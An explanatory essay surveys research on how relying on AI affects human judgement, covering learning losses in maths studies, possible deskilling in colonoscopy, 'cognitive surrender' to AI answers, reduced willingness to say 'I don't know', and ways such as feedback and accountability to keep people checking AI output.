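Judgement is the ability to decide what to believe or do when no rule settles the matter. Its four parts are framing the question, weighing the evidence, knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, and being accountable for the decision. A doctor with a tired patient, for example, has to decide whether to ask about sleep, diet or mood, weigh a borderline blood test against the patient's history, recognise when the case needs a specialist, and justify the choice if it goes wrong. An AI system can help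 with the first three parts, but it can't be accountable for the decision because it holds no licence and pays no damages. Most experiments cover only weighing evidence and knowing one's limits, because researchers choose the questions and participants face few consequences for wrong answers.

### How reliance could feed on itself

Many researchers suspect that relying on AI makes its answers harder to check and further reliance more attractive. People need knowledge to check an answer and practice to gain and keep that knowledge, but letting AI do the work removes the practice. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes one version of this idea, the "cognitive debt cycle", which Choudhuri and colleagues proposed after surveying 299 science and engineering students.

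*Cognitive Debt* (2026) turns the idea into a mathematical model. Each person has a stock of unaided ability and a debt, which is the work they produced with AI and could not reproduce or correct alone. In each period they choose how much demanding work to hand over to AI and how much to practise, and practice reduces the debt. Using AI purely as a tutor doesn't count as handing work over. The model makes the assumptions explicit, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way.

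The loop can start without anyone being lazy. The 30p check, for example, was worth making only when an answer had more than a 7.5% chance of being wrong. If lack of practice halves the share of errors the person catches, that threshold doubles to 15%. Fewer answers are then worth checking, so the person gets even less practice.

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who seem to have been caught in a loop, where relying on AI led them to rely on it more. When two of them got stuck, they asked AI for more help instead of repairing their own understanding. Another student used AI for parts of a project that were new to them, and found it hard to tell whether its many changes were on the right track. Some students felt ashamed of relying on AI, which the researchers think gave them less reason to stop. Accounts like these show that the loop is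 possible but not how common it is. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, and most experiments test only one step of the loop.

### Learning with answers on demand

The best-known experiment on AI and learning took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards to protect learning.

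Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the textbook group during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) conclude that students used the model as a "crutch". The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed the harm. This is good evidence that a tool's design matters, though it doesn't show that GPT Tutor taught students more than their textbooks did.

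That experiment covered one school and a model that is now old. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for a similar effect among ordinary users of ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to read and manipulate a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high schools and 9% in middle schools. The researchers detected no change among Grade 5 pupils, who are about ten.

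When students took a college placement test under supervision, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would once have got 60% right would now get about 53%. Without supervision the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students could ask a chatbot during the test.

It is hard to think of another cause that would produce both results. But Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI, and the students whose study time fell may not be the ones who took the placement test. The result for supervised tests is also imprecise because it comes from 6,698 responses. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

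*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the correct solutions. The researchers removed GPT-5 for the last three problems. The table compares these participants with people who never had AI.

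| Last three problems | Right, after losing AI | Right, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The effect in the first row is too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying answers. This and other exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone before anyone could use the AI. The gap in right answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

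Participants in the second experiment also reported how they had used the AI. Those who mainly asked for answers later got 65% right on their own, while those who asked for hints got 76%. This gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each approach rather than the effect of the approach itself. People who had access to the AI but said they never used it got 89% right, compared with 77% for people who had no access. Neither group had help from AI, so that gap probably reflects the kind of person who turns help down.

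The sessions took about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments can't show how long the effect lasts. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which Barcaui found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 124 adults did logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. For 20 minutes, some participants could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal the right position of one object. When the help ended, every group was equally accurate, but the group that had been able to get help for the smallest fraction of a point took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help.

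Participants improved more if they had spent more time working alone, while the number of times they asked for help made no clear difference. Those who never asked for help nearly doubled the number of objects they placed correctly per minute with less than an hour of practice. The help revealed one position at a time and left most of the puzzle to solve, so the experiment tested a milder form of help than a chatbot that supplies the whole answer.

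Wu and colleagues describe research by Shen and Tamkin, who found that AI help can weaken programmers' grasp of concepts and their ability to read and debug code. Programmers need those same abilities to find mistakes in code that AI has written. Some participants avoided the loss by staying mentally engaged while they used the AI.

### Losing a skill

Deskilling means losing an ability one already had, which is different from learning less than one could have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They included only procedures done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

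Before they started using the software, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when they examined patients without it, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and a missed adenoma can become a fatal cancer. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and detection can vary with the season. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the software wasn't there to prompt them. If so, their detection rate might recover quickly.

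Any loss in doctors' unaided detection has to be weighed against the gain when they use AI. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies, and doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of those with AI and 27.3% of those without. The gain came mainly from very small growths, and the rate for advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, was about the same. If AI added 2 percentage points to detection when it was on and took away 6 when it was off, doctors would have to use it in more than three-quarters of procedures to find more adenomas overall. A hospital that uses the software for only some patients could therefore find fewer adenomas than if it had never bought it.

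### Effort at work and in essays

Two widely quoted studies from 2025 are weaker evidence than their reputation suggests. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI in office work and collected 936 examples of that use. People with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

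The survey relies on people's own accounts of their effort and can't show which came first. The link could also be sensible, since people probably trust AI most on the tasks it does well, and those tasks need the least scrutiny. Lee and colleagues also found that effort shifted towards verifying information, fitting the AI's responses into the work and overseeing the task.

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays using a language model, a search engine or neither. Those who used the model had the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions, and those who had to stop using the model still showed reduced connectivity.

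Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design needed about 159 participants. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they corrected for running so many. Even if AI made no difference, 1,000 uncorrected tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 50 positive results. Weaker connectivity also doesn't necessarily mean less thinking. The finding about quotations is more solid but less surprising, because people remember sentences they wrote themselves better than sentences they pasted. People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who had no tools. Neither finding shows that anyone became worse at writing.

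### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrasted it with offloading, in which a person hands over one step, such as a multiplication, but stays in charge of solving the problem.

In one experiment, participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT with hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

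In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the AI's answers were false. In a second experiment, with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, people who used the AI more than once solved 71% of the puzzles when its answer was right and 12% when it was wrong.

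When people in the first experiment consulted the AI, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, but it probably understates the effect on people who used the AI, since they consulted it on only about half the puzzles.

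Whether surrender is bad depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, access to AI raised scores by about 25 points when its answers were right and lowered them by about 14 when they were wrong. At those rates, people do better with AI as long as it is right more than 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. The experiments recorded people's answers but not how they thought, so someone who read the AI's explanation carefully and missed the flaw would look the same as someone who copied the answer without reading it.

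### Giving up "I don't know"

People who ask an AI system may also become less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

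In the third study, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. The wrong answers in the table are what remained after subtracting the right answers and the refusals.

| Third study (843 people) | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
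| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When no money was at stake, people lost nothing by guessing wrong, and the same incentive encourages language models to guess. The rows with money at stake are therefore more informative. At those rates, a person without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and a person with AI about 36 cents. Payment made people with AI consult it less often and override it more, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without it.

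Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. People used to good chatbots had some reason to expect a good answer, since GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on all but the hardest question when the researchers tried them. The fall in the share of right answers from 28% to 11% is harder to justify as sensible delegation, because some people must have dropped an answer they knew, or would have reached, in favour of the AI's.

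In the final study, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as search summaries do. When no money was at stake, refusals fell from 35% to 1%, so advice can have this effect even when people don't ask for it. It is unclear whether refusals would fall as far with an AI that is usually right. They probably should fall in that case, because someone who has just received reliable information no longer has to say they don't know.

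### The case against alarm

People had similar worries about calculators and search engines, and most have no reason to regret forgetting how to do long division. AI may likewise free people to spend their effort on something more useful, as some of the office workers in the survey by Lee and colleagues seem to have done. The experiments on learning can't rule this out, because they measured what people lost on the task they handed over but not what they gained by spending the time on something else.

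Rismanchian and colleagues reply that a student with a calculator still has to work out which numbers to multiply and whether the result makes sense, while a student who pastes the whole problem into a chatbot does neither. That difference is real, but their claim that calculators and search engines brought no comparable loss of knowledge goes too far. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things.

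Losing a skill matters most when people need it to learn something else or to supervise the AI. Liu and colleagues point out that a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if software can handle every fraction. An endoscopist needs to recognise adenomas to judge whether the software has marked one. But an adult who lets AI format a spreadsheet may lose that skill without ever missing it.

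AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. The ChatGPT group also improved more than people who received help written by human tutors, but that difference could have been due to chance. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring programme for disadvantaged students in which the AI could discuss strategy but not supply answers. It concludes that AI used this way can help students manage their own learning.

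Better models alone may not make much difference. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis pooling earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used the more capable ChatGPT-4. The results from Turkey and the logic puzzles suggest that it matters more how much of the work the student still does.

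### Where people still judge better

If AI judged everything better than people, losing human judgement would do less harm to accuracy, though somebody would still have to be responsible for the decisions. In forecasting, people no longer have a clear advantage. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared professional forecasters with the best AI bots on questions from summer 2026 and found a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

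People did better than AI models at choosing between proposals for AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance.

These results differ partly because the researchers judged correctness in different ways. A forecast can be checked against what happens, but nobody carried out both proposals in each pair to see which worked better. The 77% therefore measures how far people agree with experts, and people with similar training may share the same blind spots. Even so, the comparison suggests that human judgement still adds something when a question has no quick, objective answer, although its contribution is hardest to prove on such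 questions.

### Training people and testing what they understand

The most encouraging result on catching AI errors comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each puzzle they solved and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

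Participants given payment and feedback still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They received both together, so it isn't clear which of them helped, and nobody tested whether the improvement lasted after the payment and feedback stopped. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, but teachers and employers could provide something similar through exercises in which some AI answers contain known errors. Short lessons have already improved narrower skills, such as noticing contradictions in an answer or looking up who runs a website.

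Another approach is to have people do the work themselves before they see the AI's version. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports on a May 2026 study at Yale in which first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes using AI drafts. The quality of their notes generally held up, even though the drafts often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had a symptom. A student who has already written a note has something to compare the draft with. Two-thirds of the students called the drafts helpful as a starting point, but 21% thought the tool might make it harder to learn to write a good note. It would take a later test without AI to show whether they had learned less.

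People also check more carefully when someone will hold them responsible. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their overreliance on automated aids. Axios mentions a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Making a person formally responsible for an AI answer may therefore achieve little unless someone also looks at the results.

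Some institutions have started to test whether people understand the work they submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI but requires a video in which an author explains the work. Its organisers say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them (STOC 2027 programme committee, 2026, *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*). A video is harder to fake than a written summary, but an author could still read out an AI-written script. Live questions would be a stronger test because the author couldn't prepare every answer, but reviewers would have to find time to ask them.
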